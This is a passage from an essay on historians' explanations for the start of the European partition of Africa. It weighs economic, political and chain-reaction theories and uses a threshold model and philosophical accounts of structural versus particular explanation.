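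Another economic theory, which Foeken takes from Robbins, resembles Koponen's account of tariffs but traces the trouble to the lack of an authority above states that could keep trade free. It describes British policy after November 1882 well but does not explain the events of 1876, when neither Leopold nor Brazza was responding to a new barrier on the Congo. A related theory attributes Germany's entry to a fear of exclusion. According to Foeken, German merchants wrongly thought that an Anglo-French agreement had divided the whole west coast of Africa. The agreement covered only the coast from Senegal to Sierra Leone, and the two governments never ratified it.

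The political theories mostly concern Bismarck. One is that he used Africa to manage the balance of power in Europe and keep France from allying with Russia. Wehler argues that he used it to calm social unrest at home. Foeken accepts that both considerations influenced him, but Bismarck's aggressive colonial policy began in 1884 and lasted about a year, so it cannot have started the partition. Foeken suggests that a similar explanation could apply to Portugal. The depression hit its mainly agricultural economy hard, and its leaders used the memory of an imperial past against urban radicals. This helps explain why Portugal defended its old claim, but others had begun the advances that threatened it.

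Foeken comes closest to a general account of Leopold and Brazza when he discusses the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter thought capitalism was peaceful by nature, and blamed imperialism on a warrior class that had survived from an earlier age and wanted expansion for its own sake. Leopold and Brazza resemble members of such a class. But no such class was in power in Belgium or France, and Foeken says the two men were able to act on their ideas "more or less 'by accident'". If that is right, Schumpeter's theory describes them well but does not explain why they were able to act.

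Local explanations have trouble with the start of the partition for another reason. John Galbraith, a historian of the British Empire, argued that disorder on a colony's frontier drew officials into the land beyond it. This can explain how an existing colony grows, but Leopold had no colony in Africa to protect. Here too, Robinson and Gallagher's Egyptian crisis came too late to be the cause.

Foeken concludes that none of the general theories explains why European expansion in Central Africa began in the second half of the 1870s, but that they do help explain the treaties that divided the region in 1882–85. By then governments felt the economic stagnation more seriously, supporters of expansion such as Ferry had come to power in France, Bismarck was working to keep France isolated, and Britain had occupied Egypt. Foeken adds that no single theory is the whole truth, because ministers usually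 had several reasons for a decision and historians find it hard to weigh them.

The first part depends partly on a definition. Political scientists usually reserve "imperialism" for the foreign policy of states. By that definition, the partition of Central Africa began only when France ratified Brazza's treaties in 1882, and Foeken admits that all the general theories then offer at least some explanation. He prefers a wider definition, which covers any deliberate attempt to dominate another society, because the narrower one leaves out Leopold. The wider definition dates the start of expansion to 1879. Under either definition, two men acted largely on their own account before the governments became rivals in the region. A defender of general causes can call the earlier period a prelude, but still has to explain it, because without it France would have had no treaties to ratify.

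### Does the depression of 1873 explain the start?

Defenders of a structural explanation can reply that the economic pressure was older than either venture, since prices began to fall in 1873, two years before Leopold turned to Africa. Foeken answers that people did not seriously feel the stagnation until 1882, and that in the late 1870s liberalism was still flourishing and rivalry among the major powers was weak.

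He probably puts this too strongly. His own summary of Wehler lists 1873–79 as a period of industrial crisis in Germany, and he says the German call for colonies grew louder from the end of the 1870s. Most European states were also raising tariffs by then. The pressure increased over a decade or so, and 1882 is too late a starting date.

An earlier date still does not connect the depression to the two men. Leopold had wanted a colony since 1860, thirteen years before prices fell, and Belgian industrialists, who might have felt the slump, would not join him. Brazza wanted to solve a geographical puzzle and build a French trading empire. When he asked for support in 1879, the depression was six years old, and the French government still avoided close involvement. The economic explanation works better for 1882, when a parliament more favourable to protection ratified his treaties. Falling prices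 may have made people more willing to listen to Leopold's and Stanley's talk of new markets, but that is a much smaller role than starting the partition.

A better reply comes from outside Central Africa. Boahen, whom Foeken quotes, dates the start of the whole partition to 1879 because of three events that year: France sent three missions to explore routes for a railway across the Sahara, France appointed Major Gustave Borgnis-Desbordes to command in Upper Senegal and push inland, and Stanley and Brazza raced each other on the Congo. The French state was therefore advancing in West Africa in the same year that it declined to take responsibility for Brazza. Foeken's result is good evidence about the Congo, but it does not show that private adventurers started the partition everywhere.

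### French officers in the western Sudan

The French government began the expansion in West Africa, but its officers decided much of what followed. The western Sudan is the savanna inland from Senegal, mostly in present-day Mali, and is not part of the modern state of Sudan. French officers there often began campaigns without authorisation and told civilian officials in Dakar and Paris afterwards. In 1891 war resumed with Samori, who ruled a large state on the upper Niger, and each side accused the other of breaking a treaty. By 1900 the French army had occupied much of the region.

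The standard history, Kanya-Forstner's *The conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), is subtitled "a study in French military imperialism". In later work, which Foeken summarises, he traced French expansion to illusions, including the belief that the West African interior was rich, and to the way the government made decisions. Ministers changed so often that few felt responsible for the results, while the officials who ran colonial affairs had considerable independence. The government relied largely on officers in the field for information, so a minister could not easily check a report that a war was unavoidable. These officers were hostile to Britain and wanted to expand.

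This explanation is partly particular, because it depends on what certain officers did, and partly general, because it describes lasting features of French government that would have encouraged unauthorised campaigns whoever was in command. It does not apply to Leopold, who directed his venture himself.

### Unauthorised expansion since 1816

Unauthorised action was common well beyond the western Sudan. Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) collects cases in which people on the edge of a state or empire planned and carried out an expansion without authorisation from leaders in the capital. In Anderson's account, they first took the territory, and the government then decided whether to keep it.

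Anderson looked for every territory that a great power acquired between 1816 and 2014. The acquisition had to be coercive and successful, and the power had to intend it to last. The land had to be foreign and have inhabitants or a prior claimant. He found 258 cases. He classed an acquisition as intentional if a head of government or a responsible minister had ordered or approved it beforehand. He classed it as inadvertent only if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that nobody in the capital had done so. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22 percent) were inadvertent, including 24 in sub-Saharan Africa.

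His list includes Gabon and Congo in 1880, during Brazza's second expedition, and the French Sudan in two parts, in 1883 and 1893. It also includes South-West Africa, Togoland and East Africa, three of the four territories that Foeken says Bismarck annexed in 1884–85. Foeken explains those annexations by Bismarck's motives, whereas Anderson emphasises that traders and other agents acted first. Both accounts can be true, because Bismarck could have refused the territory these agents had taken.

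Anderson's 22 percent figure covers two centuries and most of the world, so it is not the share of the partition that was unauthorised. It also excludes Portugal and Leopold's venture, the largest private one of the partition, because the data count neither Portugal nor Belgium as a great power. Within its scope the figure may be too low. Anderson points out that the records are often thin and that embarrassed governments had reason to hide these episodes.

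More seriously, he excluded failures, because historians seldom record claims that governments quietly disowned. The data can therefore be used to compare two kinds of successful expansion, but not to show how often governments accepted unauthorised claims. Governments did sometimes refuse them. In 1835 the British colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up land that his agents had claimed in the Transkei, in present-day South Africa. In 1881 the French government rejected an annexation treaty that the officer Joseph Galliéni had negotiated, because it disliked the terms.

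### Chance or a common pattern?

No government planned these acquisitions, but they were more common in territories without a telegraph link to the outside world. In Anderson's data, 38 percent of acquisitions were inadvertent in territories without a link, and 8 percent in territories with one. The difference remained large after he allowed for the date, the distance from the capital and several other factors. Shortly before one of his agents conquered Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." A historian who thinks the partition was a series of accidents might cite these cases, but if they had depended only on the temperaments of individual officers, they should have been about equally common wherever officers served.

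Governments' reasons for keeping such territory were also fairly consistent. By the time a minister heard the news, his country had already spent money and lives, the public often supported their countrymen, and withdrawal looked humiliating. Anderson argues that agents knew this and used it. Agents who expected their government's support were taking a much smaller risk than it seems. When Cecil Rhodes sent expeditions into what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel more pressure to rescue them.

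Anderson also found that risk discouraged unauthorised expansion. When an acquisition threatened trouble with another great power or a strong regional state, 9 percent of cases were inadvertent, compared with 32 percent otherwise. This result is less certain than the one for the telegraph, because it loses statistical significance once he controls for sub-Saharan Africa. The region had many inadvertent cases, and the data cannot separate the effect of low risk from the effects of other differences between the region and the rest of the world.

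Unauthorised seizures were therefore common and regular enough to count as a pattern with shared conditions behind it. Given this pattern, it is unsurprising that some French officer would overstep his orders on the upper Niger, though nobody in Paris could have used it to predict which officer or when. But the proportion of unauthorised cases does not measure how much of the partition was contingent. Brazza's first expedition depended on a family friendship even though it had a minister's backing. An unauthorised seizure could also be fairly predictable if ten ambitious officers wanted the same town.

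Poor communications also cannot explain why the partition happened when it did, because they were at least as bad in 1850. According to Anderson, intentional expansion increased during the scramble, and most acquisitions in his data had approval from the capital. Unauthorised acquisitions in sub-Saharan Africa became more frequent as well. His list has nine between 1840 and 1879 and twelve between 1880 and 1900, more than twice as many per decade. These numbers are small, but they suggest that from about 1880 more agents were able to take land, or that governments had become more willing to keep what their agents took.

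## The view that each annexation brought on the next

Unauthorised acquisitions may have become more frequent after 1880 because agents saw rivals taking land and did not want to be left behind. Ministers in Europe may have reasoned the same way. If so, each annexation made another more likely by increasing what the other powers stood to lose by waiting. The annexations would then be causally linked, rather than separate accidents or parallel effects of conditions in Europe.

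Something small could have started such a chain reaction, and ministers who did not want colonies could have carried it on. It could have continued until there was little land left to claim, which would help explain why Europe took nearly all of Africa. Historians who hold this view disagree mainly about where the chain began.

### The British occupation of Egypt

Robinson and Gallagher argued that the sequence began in Egypt, which was formally a province of the Ottoman Empire but largely ran its own affairs. According to Gresham College's *Great Britain and the ‘Scramble for Africa’*, the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, bought 45 percent of the shares in the Suez Canal Company in 1875, a day before the French government tried to do the same. The khedive, Egypt's ruler, soon went bankrupt, and Britain and France took joint control of his finances. In September 1881 Egyptian nationalists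 rebelled against foreign influence, and the following June riots in Alexandria killed 50 Europeans and 170 Egyptians. William Gladstone had become prime minister in 1880 after promising to end British expansion overseas, but his government sent troops, who occupied the country in less than two months.

In Robinson and Gallagher's account, the occupation of Egypt ended Anglo-French cooperation. France had lost its share of control over Egypt, and when talks about the future of the joint arrangement failed, it looked for compensation elsewhere in Africa. Britain now had to defend its position in Egypt, which gave ministers a reason to keep other powers away from the upper Nile. E-International Relations quotes their judgement that the occupation "inflated the importance of trivial disputes between European powers". A dispute over a West African river mouth, which two governments might once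 have settled by letter, became part of a larger quarrel about Egypt.

On this theory, the partition could have happened without anyone wanting an African empire. Robinson and Gallagher wrote in *The Partition of Africa* (1962) that Bismarck, Ferry, Gladstone and Salisbury "had no solid belief in African empire" and even sneered at the movement. They extended their argument from Britain to the other powers and treated imperialism as an effect of the partition instead of its cause. A critic quoted in the Social Science Library's summary called the chapter "the most Afrocentric interpretation ever advanced", presumably because it traces so much to events in Africa. Cain (1980) describes their work as an attempt to discredit the view that economic change in Europe played any important part.

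Their claim about Egypt concerns only the timing of the partition. As Foeken quotes it, without the occupation there is no reason to suppose that any international scrambles for Africa "would have begun when they did". That explains why the partition came after 1880 rather than in some other decade, but leaves open whether another crisis would have started a scramble in 1890.

A chain that started in Egypt would also have earlier causes. The Victorian Web reproduces a passage in which Robinson and Gallagher gave most weight to "the danger of a general Ottoman collapse". Ronald Hyam's review article *The Partition of Africa* (1964) cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who thought that Disraeli's highly personal decision to buy the canal shares was a precondition of the occupation, and that Gladstone would never have bought them. If MacDonagh was right and the scramble began in Egypt, it depended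 partly on who was prime minister in 1875.

### French plans that came before Egypt

The main objection to this theory is that the scramble had started before British troops landed in Egypt. Leopold had been at work since 1876, and Stanley and Brazza were competing on the Congo by 1880. A defender of the theory could call these private ventures, but it is harder to say that of the French advance in West Africa, which *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa* (Newbury and Kanya-Forstner, 1969) traced through the ministries' files.

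In July 1876 the French minister for the navy and colonies told the governor of Senegal that France was gathering its strength to recover its position in Europe and could not take on costly commitments abroad. By 1879–80 the government was willing to make political claims in the West African interior and accept the military and financial burden. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner attribute this change above all to Freycinet, as minister of public works and then prime minister, and to Jauréguiberry, the navy minister who was so reluctant to pay for Brazza. They considered changes in French politics, changes in foreign relations and pressure from merchants, but found that none of these was enough to explain it.

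When French officials pressed their claims along the West African coast in 1882–83, they were therefore continuing a policy that was three years old. They did respond to Britain, but to its actions in West Africa. Jauréguiberry's ministry decided to put gunboats on the Niger partly because of rumours that the British were moving upriver towards Timbuktu. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner keep the idea of a chain reaction, but they conclude that it began with the start of French imperialism in West Africa, which they consider the principal cause of the scramble.

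Other historians dispute the Egyptian theory's account of British policy. Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, denies that Britain went into Egypt reluctantly to protect the canal from disorder, and argues that governments of both parties were upholding important and growing British interests there. He also denies that the occupation set off the scramble in West or East Africa. *The Scramble for East Africa* argues that the documents offer little support for the theory's claim that Britain acted in East Africa because it needed to control the Nile, and that the order of events does not fit that claim. It gives more weight to relations with Germany, local treaties and hopes of trade.

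Robinson defended a revised version of this view in 1972. He argued that Europeans could conquer and govern a territory only if some of its elites collaborated, and that Britain invaded Egypt because it had run short of reliable collaborators. Since collaboration could break down anywhere, the French advance of 1879 might also have had a local cause. Some evidence supports this, as the governor of Senegal had long worried that the Tokolor, who ruled a large Muslim state in the interior, were gaining influence on the upper Senegal. But Newbury and Kanya-Forstner argue that the crucial decisions were made in Paris. And if every region had its own crisis, then the crisis in Egypt did not set off the others.

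Stressing the word "international" makes the theory easier to defend. A state that pushes inland from its existing colony has not yet started an international scramble, and before 1882 the rivals on the Congo were acting without formal government authority. On this reading, the occupation of Egypt turned scattered advances into a contest between states. This version is more plausible, but it no longer explains why the advances began.

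### The balance that held before 1880

France began to conquer Algeria in 1830 without setting off a scramble for the rest of Africa. A chain reaction therefore needs conditions in which one annexation provokes another, and these must have been missing for most of the century. G. N. Sanderson, a historian of the Nile valley, discusses the subject in *The European Partition of Africa: Coincidence or Conjuncture?*, the opening essay of Penrose's collection *European Imperialism and the Partition of Africa* (1975). If the partition was a coincidence, several powers happened to expand at the same time for their own reasons, whereas in a conjuncture, circumstances combined so that each power's moves affected the others.

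According to Foeken, Sanderson looked for the cause in "changing stabilizing factors", meaning changes in what had kept the situation steady. The most important of these factors seems to have been British paramountcy, in which Britain was the most influential outside power on much of the coast without governing it. Britain traded freely and let others trade, and it had little reason to make exclusive claims while no other strong state made them. It also helped that after 1871 France put its recovery in Europe first, Bismarck refused to consider colonies, and Britain would not recognise Portugal's claim to the mouth of the Congo.

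Influence without a treaty gave Britain no title that another European government had to respect, so it was useful only against rivals who also had none. Foeken, drawing on Sanderson's later work, writes that once France had ratified Brazza's treaties, the British policy of informal influence in the region "had become worthless". Britain then had to make a formal claim, support another power's, or accept the loss. A single power that began making formal claims could force the same choice on the others.

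Sanderson's chapter *The European Partition of Africa* also describes a change in how Europeans saw the world. Steamships and railways had shortened distances so much that industrial states could imagine running out of new markets. The depression seemed to confirm the danger, with an especially severe recession in some countries between 1878 and 1884. These are shared conditions of the kind Koponen described, but they also affect how governments react to one another. A minister who thinks land and markets are limited will be more alarmed by a rival's annexation than one who thinks there is plenty left.

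Explaining a scramble by the loss of stability risks being circular, because a scramble is itself a loss of stability. The explanation is stronger where historians can independently date the loss of a stabilising factor, as they can with French caution, which was still official policy in July 1876 but was gone by 1880.

### Why one claim led to another

Governments often claimed land mainly to keep a rival out of it. In 1878 the head of the French colonial department wrote that British efforts to make contact with Segou, a city on the Niger, had drawn his attention to the upper Senegal. Galliéni, who negotiated a treaty with the ruler of Segou, reported in 1881 that it would last only a few years, but would meanwhile fend off the British and lull the ruler's suspicions. Neither man was thinking about Egypt, and their reasons for acting did not depend on what the land was worth.

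A government could also react to a move that nobody had made. In 1877 Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in South Africa, believed that trouble with Germany was developing there and urged huge annexations to forestall it. Germany took no African territory until 1884. If expected annexations could have the same effect as real ones, a false rumour might start a chain of annexations. A chain might also start without any particular first mover, if enough officials expected somebody to move.

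Other powers feared tariffs, so a French or Portuguese claim gave them a reason to act, whereas Leopold's promise of free trade made his claim easier to accept. This is hard to reconcile with a simple chain reaction, because an annexation by an owner who seemed harmless could make the next one less urgent.

The habit of "pegging out claims" depended on how much land was left. While most of the interior was unclaimed, a government could ignore an unknown district and come back to it later. As the unclaimed area shrank, a government that waited was more likely to find that somebody else had claimed the district first. Governments therefore had more reason to claim land they knew little about as the partition went on, even if they learned nothing new about what it contained.

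Prestige depended less on any particular piece of land. The Portuguese novelist Eça de Queiroz, whom Hyam quotes, wrote that his compatriots took comfort in counting their possessions on the map: "we have eight, we have nine; we are a colonial power". A country that judges itself this way can fall behind when others gain territory, even if it loses none.

### Germany's annexations of 1884–85

After years of refusing colonies, Bismarck annexed four stretches of the African coast within ten months. German writers call the fear of being shut out of Africa *Torschlusspanik*, or panic at the closing of the door. Foeken thinks the word is much too strong, and adds that Bismarck could keep the Congo open to German trade without colonies, by rejecting the Anglo-Portuguese treaty and recognising Leopold's association.

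Bismarck wanted better relations with France, and the quarrel over Egypt let him take the French side against Britain, as he did at a conference in London in June 1884. His colonial policy also served to improve relations with France. He told a visitor that his map of Africa lay in Europe, with Russia on one side, France on the other and Germany in the middle. If relations with France were his main reason for taking colonies, the British occupation of Egypt did contribute to the German annexations, though hardly because Germany wanted land near the Nile.

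But Bismarck also had an election to win in October 1884, and its date did not depend on events in Africa. Earlier steps by other powers gave him something to fear and a quarrel to exploit, while German politics gave him a reason to exploit it that year. Those earlier steps therefore only partly explain Germany's annexations.

Foeken writes that after 1885 the partition came to a relative standstill and resumed some five years later. This is harder to reconcile with a self-sustaining chain of annexations. If each annexation had made the next more urgent, governments should have hurried instead. A defender of the view can point out that agents kept collecting treaties and that governments needed time to turn them into agreements. Even so, the pause suggests that the chain needed some outside pressure to keep going.

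### Italy's reaction

In 1881 France occupied Tunisia, where some 50,000 Italians had settled. According to the historian Robert Hess, whom Foeken follows, even the occupation did not give Italy colonial ambitions. Some Italian politicians decided only after Bismarck's annexations that a great power could not stay out of Africa. Hess sums up their reasoning as "Germany has acted; Italy must act". In February 1885 Italian troops landed at Massawa, on the Red Sea coast of present-day Eritrea.

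The contrast makes this one of the clearest cases of imitation. France had taken a country where Italians had a real stake, while Germany had taken nothing Italy wanted. If Italy had mainly been trying to keep land from rivals, it should have reacted more strongly to France than to Germany. Germany's example may have mattered more because Germany had also been a newly united state without colonies, and once it took some, Italy lost its best excuse for having none.

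Hess probably overstates how sudden the change was. The Italian government had already taken over a trading station at Assab, farther down the coast, in 1882. That was a small and hesitant start, and Germany's example seems to have led Italy to make colonial expansion a policy.

### Four starting dates

The usual candidates for the start of the scramble are 1876, 1879, 1882 and 1884, and each choice favours a different explanation.

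Pakenham starts in 1876 with Leopold, so the first mover is a private individual whose own country did not support him, and industrial growth and rivalry explain why others reacted. Boahen's date of 1879 gives the French state an equal place at the beginning. That date fits Newbury and Kanya-Forstner's argument, and it means that any explanation has to account for decisions in Paris before turning to London or Cairo.

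If the partition began in 1882, an Egyptian revolt and the British response triggered it, and the earlier French and Congolese ventures were a prelude that might have stayed small. Historians who choose 1884 are thinking of Germany. Hargreaves, in *Towards a History of the Partition of Africa*, says that Europeans divided most of the continent between 1884 and 1898. At least four powers were involved by 1884, so a historian who starts in that year mainly has to explain how regional contests became a general one.

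Wilfrid Blunt, an English critic of the occupation of Egypt, thought instead that the partition "may be said to have begun" at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. In his view, the powers gave France a free hand in Tunisia there in return for Britain's acquisition of Cyprus. If he was right, the partition began with a bargain between governments.

Some of these dates are compatible, because they mark the start of different things. In Central Africa, Foeken finds exploration until 1879, private attempts to secure exclusive rights until 1882, claims to sovereignty in 1883–84 and then general diplomacy. But if the French government had committed itself to expansion by 1880, the occupation of Egypt in 1882 could only have sped up the scramble or spread it, not started it.

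### A threshold model with six powers

Even if each annexation depended on an earlier one, a simple model shows that the partition as a whole need not have been fragile. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined an actor's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that actor does. At this point, the actor begins to expect more gain than loss from acting.

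Suppose six powers must each decide whether to start taking African territory. Each has a threshold, which is the number of powers that must have acted before it will act too. Let F(*n*) be the number of powers whose threshold is *n* or lower. The F(0) powers with a threshold of zero act first. Whenever *n* powers have acted, every power with a threshold of *n* or lower joins them, which brings the total to F(*n*). The process stops when F(*n*) = *n*, because no other power has a reason to act.

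With thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first power acts unprompted, the second follows it, the third follows them, and so on until all six have acted. With thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, two powers act unprompted, two more join them, and the last two follow, so all six act in this case too. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the thresholds of the real powers.

The difference appears when one power is missing, for instance because its leading advocate of colonies never came to office:

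| Power removed | Others that act, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Others that act, thresholds 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | all 6 act | all 6 act |
| Lowest threshold | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Second lowest | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Third lowest | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fourth lowest | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fifth lowest | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Highest threshold | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the middle column, each power's threshold is one higher than that of the power before it, so removing any power stops all those after it. If the first is removed, none acts. In the right-hand column, enough powers act early that removing any single power does not stop the others. Removing two powers stops at least one of the others in six of the fifteen possible cases, and if the two removed are those with a threshold of zero, none acts.

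Making one power slightly more cautious can also break the fragile chain. If the power with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, the first power would act alone. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. Everyone joins in, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person acts. Two almost identical groups can therefore behave very differently, so a historian cannot infer from the size of the final total that it was bound to happen.

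The model counts the powers that act but not how much land they take, and five powers might divide a continent as fully as six. It also assumes that every earlier power has the same influence on later ones, although Italy seems to have cared more about Germany's example than about France's. The model can account for shared conditions through the thresholds, since a depression or a fear of tariffs could lower several of them at once and turn a fragile set into a robust one.

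The historical evidence on the early moves counts somewhat against the most fragile version of this view. Leopold began looking for a colony without waiting for France, and the French government turned to the West African interior for reasons that had little to do with Leopold, so both had thresholds of about zero. But even with two independent starters, the number of powers that act can still depend on one of them. With thresholds of 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all six powers act, but if either starter is missing, the other acts alone because the next power needs two others to act first.

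Much therefore depends on whether the next power would have reacted to a single rival. Britain probably would have, since France's ratification of Brazza's treaties led it to back Portugal over the Congo. This evidence is imperfect, because Brazza was racing Stanley when he made his claims, and backing Portugal is not the same as annexing land.

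## The view that the two explanations answer different questions

Koponen explains the partition by industrial growth and rivalry, while Foeken traces the start of expansion in Central Africa to what Leopold and Brazza did. Some philosophers would say that both accounts can be right, even though they seem to compete, because the two historians are explaining different things. If so, structural and particular explanations of the same events need not replace each other.

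Many social scientists reject this view because they think that more detail always makes an explanation better. They consider a structural explanation of the partition useful only until somebody has worked out who decided what.

### The preference for detail

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) quotes two theorists who prefer more detailed explanations. Jon Elster saw practical reasons for wanting more detail, but thought that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Michael Taylor held that a good explanation should be as fine-grained as possible. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* quotes another passage from Elster, in which he wrote that to explain is "to open up the black box and show the nuts and bolts".

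A claim such as "rivalry caused the partition" is hard to check until someone specifies which minister reacted to which rival. Work at this level of detail can also test broader theories. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner's research in the French ministries' files, for example, did much to weaken the theory that the scramble began in Egypt.

But Elster also held that detail has value in itself. On that view, a more detailed explanation would be better even if historians already knew the general one was true. Some everyday examples support him. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" is more informative than "Socrates died because he drank poison", and "she is crying because she is either happy or sad" hardly explains anything.

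Other examples count against him. The philosopher Hilary Putnam describes a square peg with one-inch sides that will not go through a round hole one inch across. A physicist could derive this from the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, but the shapes and sizes explain it better, because they show that the same would happen with any rigid peg and board of those dimensions.

### The cracked flask

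Jackson and Pettit's best-known example comes from a chapter of the same year, *Structural explanation in social theory*. Someone heats water in a sealed flask until it boils, and the glass cracks. The most detailed explanation is that a particular molecule struck a particular spot hard enough to start the crack. The explanation that the water was boiling mentions no molecule, but unlike the collision, it explains why another molecule would almost certainly have broken the glass if that one had missed.

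Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer. A program ensures that the machine will display the right total, although only the electrical events in the circuits produce it. Similarly, the boiling makes it very likely that some molecule will crack the glass, but it exerts no force of its own on the glass. A process explanation instead traces the events that cracked the glass.

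The two explanations give different information. The last few seconds before the crack could have gone in many ways. A process explanation picks out the actual course by identifying the molecule, the spot and the moment. A program explanation identifies what the courses that end in a cracked flask have in common. More detail about the actual course does not by itself show what would have happened in the others, so it cannot simply replace the program explanation.

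*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* agrees that general explanations are sometimes better, but denies that leaving out detail is a virtue in itself. In another of Jackson and Pettit's examples, Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The paper divides the explanation into a basis, a particular fact, and a link, a conditional connecting that fact to the result. The best basis is "Bob coughed", because it is more informative than "someone coughed". The best link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases than a conditional about Bob. Elster's preference for detail is therefore right for the basis but wrong for the link.

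### The mouth of the Congo and the whole continent

Leopold's acquisition of an outlet to the sea at the mouth of the Congo has explanations of both kinds. The process explanation includes his decision to hire Stanley, American recognition of his association, his bargain with France and the collapse of the treaty between Britain and Portugal. These facts distinguish what happened from a case in which, say, Stanley takes his plans to another employer.

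A program explanation would have to cover every possible course of events in which a European power gained the mouth of the Congo. By 1884 France and Portugal wanted it as well as Leopold, and Portugal nearly got it through its treaty with Britain. In all these courses of events, Europeans believed that the river would carry the trade of the interior, and governments feared that a rival would close it to them. Leopold's persistence is important in only some of them.

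The division into basis and link also applies here. The basis could be the French parliament's ratification of Brazza's treaties in November 1882. The link might be that when one power makes a formal claim near the river mouth, governments worried about their trade will support a claimant they consider harmless. British support for Portugal and German support for Leopold both fit this link, though two cases from one region are a weak test of it.

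The program explanation is much weaker if it starts in 1875, when only Portugal claimed the river mouth. It is easy to imagine the next ten years passing without a serious contest.

An explanation of the partition as a whole has to account for European states taking nearly all of Africa. That could have happened in different ways, including some in which France took Sokoto or Portugal took the lower Congo. Koponen's conditions may be what these possible courses of events have in common. They do not explain why the border passes just south of Maradi, but this is no more a failing than that the temperature of the water explains why the glass cracked but not where.

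The partition, however, involved a handful of powers with very different governments, whereas a flask contains an enormous number of similar molecules. The partition also happened only once, so nobody can rerun it to check an explanation, as they could by heating another flask.

### A class graded on a curve

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel showed how a question about one member of a group can differ from a question about the whole group. In his example, a teacher with 50 students announces that one will get an A, 24 will get a B and 25 will get a C. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best. Saying that she wrote a thoughtful paper wouldn't explain her grade, since the students with Bs may have done that too. But nothing about Mary explains why there was only one A, because the teacher had decided on the number beforehand.

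The teacher's decision greatly reduces the number of possible results. If each student could get any of the three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, ways to grade the class. With the curve, there are 50 choices for the student who gets the A and C(49, 24) ways to choose which 24 of the others get a B. That makes about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways, or about one in 230 million of the original possibilities.

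Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on social structures, uses Garfinkel's example to argue that people's positions can explain what they do. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* adapts one of her cases, in which Jack and Jill have a baby and Jill stays home from work. It is true that she stays home because she decided to, but if mothers earn less than fathers for the same work and the couple cannot afford childcare, other mothers in the same position would face the same pressure. This explanation applies to Jill as the occupant of a position and does not depend on her particular tastes and history.

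The paper also describes a case in which this kind of explanation would mislead. Suppose Jill is so angry about unequal pay that she plans to go back to work, but a heart condition that develops after the birth prevents her. Her position as a mother still exists, and it still puts pressure on other women, but it is not why she is at home. Leopold is a similar problem for economic theories of the partition. Belgian businesses did not share his interest in colonies, although as king of an industrial country he might seem to have needed markets for its factories.

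Several questions about Africa resemble the question of why Mary got the A. A protectorate shut out other powers, so explaining why Britain got Sokoto requires comparing its claim with France's. The Royal Niger Company's treaty with the Caliph explains the result only if France had no better claim.

Why each territory had a single European owner is a separate question, answered by the rules of protectorates and spheres of influence rather than by any comparison between Britain and France. Governments could have made those rules differently. Until 1882, for example, Britain and France jointly controlled Egypt's finances.

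The comparison with the curve does not explain why Europe took nearly all of Africa. The teacher fixed the number of As in advance and had the authority to enforce it, but nobody fixed the share of Africa that would come under European rule. Exclusive ownership limits a territory to one European owner without requiring it to have any, and Ethiopia and Liberia had none. Garfinkel's example shows that a total and its distribution can need different explanations, but it gives no reason to think that Europe was bound to take as much of Africa as it did.

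### General causes and accidents

Jackson and Pettit cite two much older writers on the same relationship. One is Montesquieu, who argued in his 1734 *Considerations* on the rise and decline of Rome that if losing one battle ruined a state, some general cause had made it certain that a single battle would bring that state down. He thought the general cause explained why one defeat was enough, though he did not deny that the battle mattered.

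This argument is weaker than the one about the flask. In boiling water, new collisions happen all the time, so it hardly matters if one molecule misses. But a state that one defeat would destroy might never suffer that defeat. To show that its fall was nearly inevitable, Montesquieu would also have to show that such a defeat was likely to come sooner or later. Similarly, to show that the partition of Africa was nearly inevitable, someone would have to show both that rivalry made European governments ready to turn a local quarrel into a general scramble and that quarrels that could start one were common.

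Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer and politician, gave accidents a larger role. In his recollections of the revolution that overthrew King Louis-Philippe in 1848, he listed general causes, including the growth of an industrial working class in Paris and a state so centralised that whoever seized the capital could control the country. He also listed accidents, such as the blunders of the opposition and the king's own weakness. He thought it superficial to attribute the revolution to either kind of cause alone, and he held that accidents could have an effect only through conditions that already existed.

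Tocqueville similarly wrote in *Democracy in America* that people obey "first causes" of which they are unaware, secondary causes they cannot foresee, and the caprices of others. Yet according to *Alexis de Tocqueville*, a historical appreciation, he came to believe that democracy was almost inevitable. These views are compatible, because a long movement towards democracy could have continued by many routes even if a particular revolution depended on a king losing his nerve.

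Tocqueville's account of 1848 differs from the flask model. In the flask, the general condition makes it almost certain that a suitable small event will follow. Tocqueville held that the general causes and the accidents were both needed, and he did not claim that different accidents would have had the same result. A historian could take either view of Africa and still agree that structural and particular explanations are both legitimate.

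### Whether structure does any causal work

In Jackson and Pettit's example, the temperature and the motion of the molecules are not competing causes of the crack, because the temperature is not an extra force alongside the molecules. In a passage that *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* quotes, they write that a rise in temperature means "nothing more or less" than that the molecules move faster. The same reasoning could answer the worry that industrial growth and rivalry had nothing left to cause if the decisions of Leopold, Ferry, Bismarck and many others together produced the partition.

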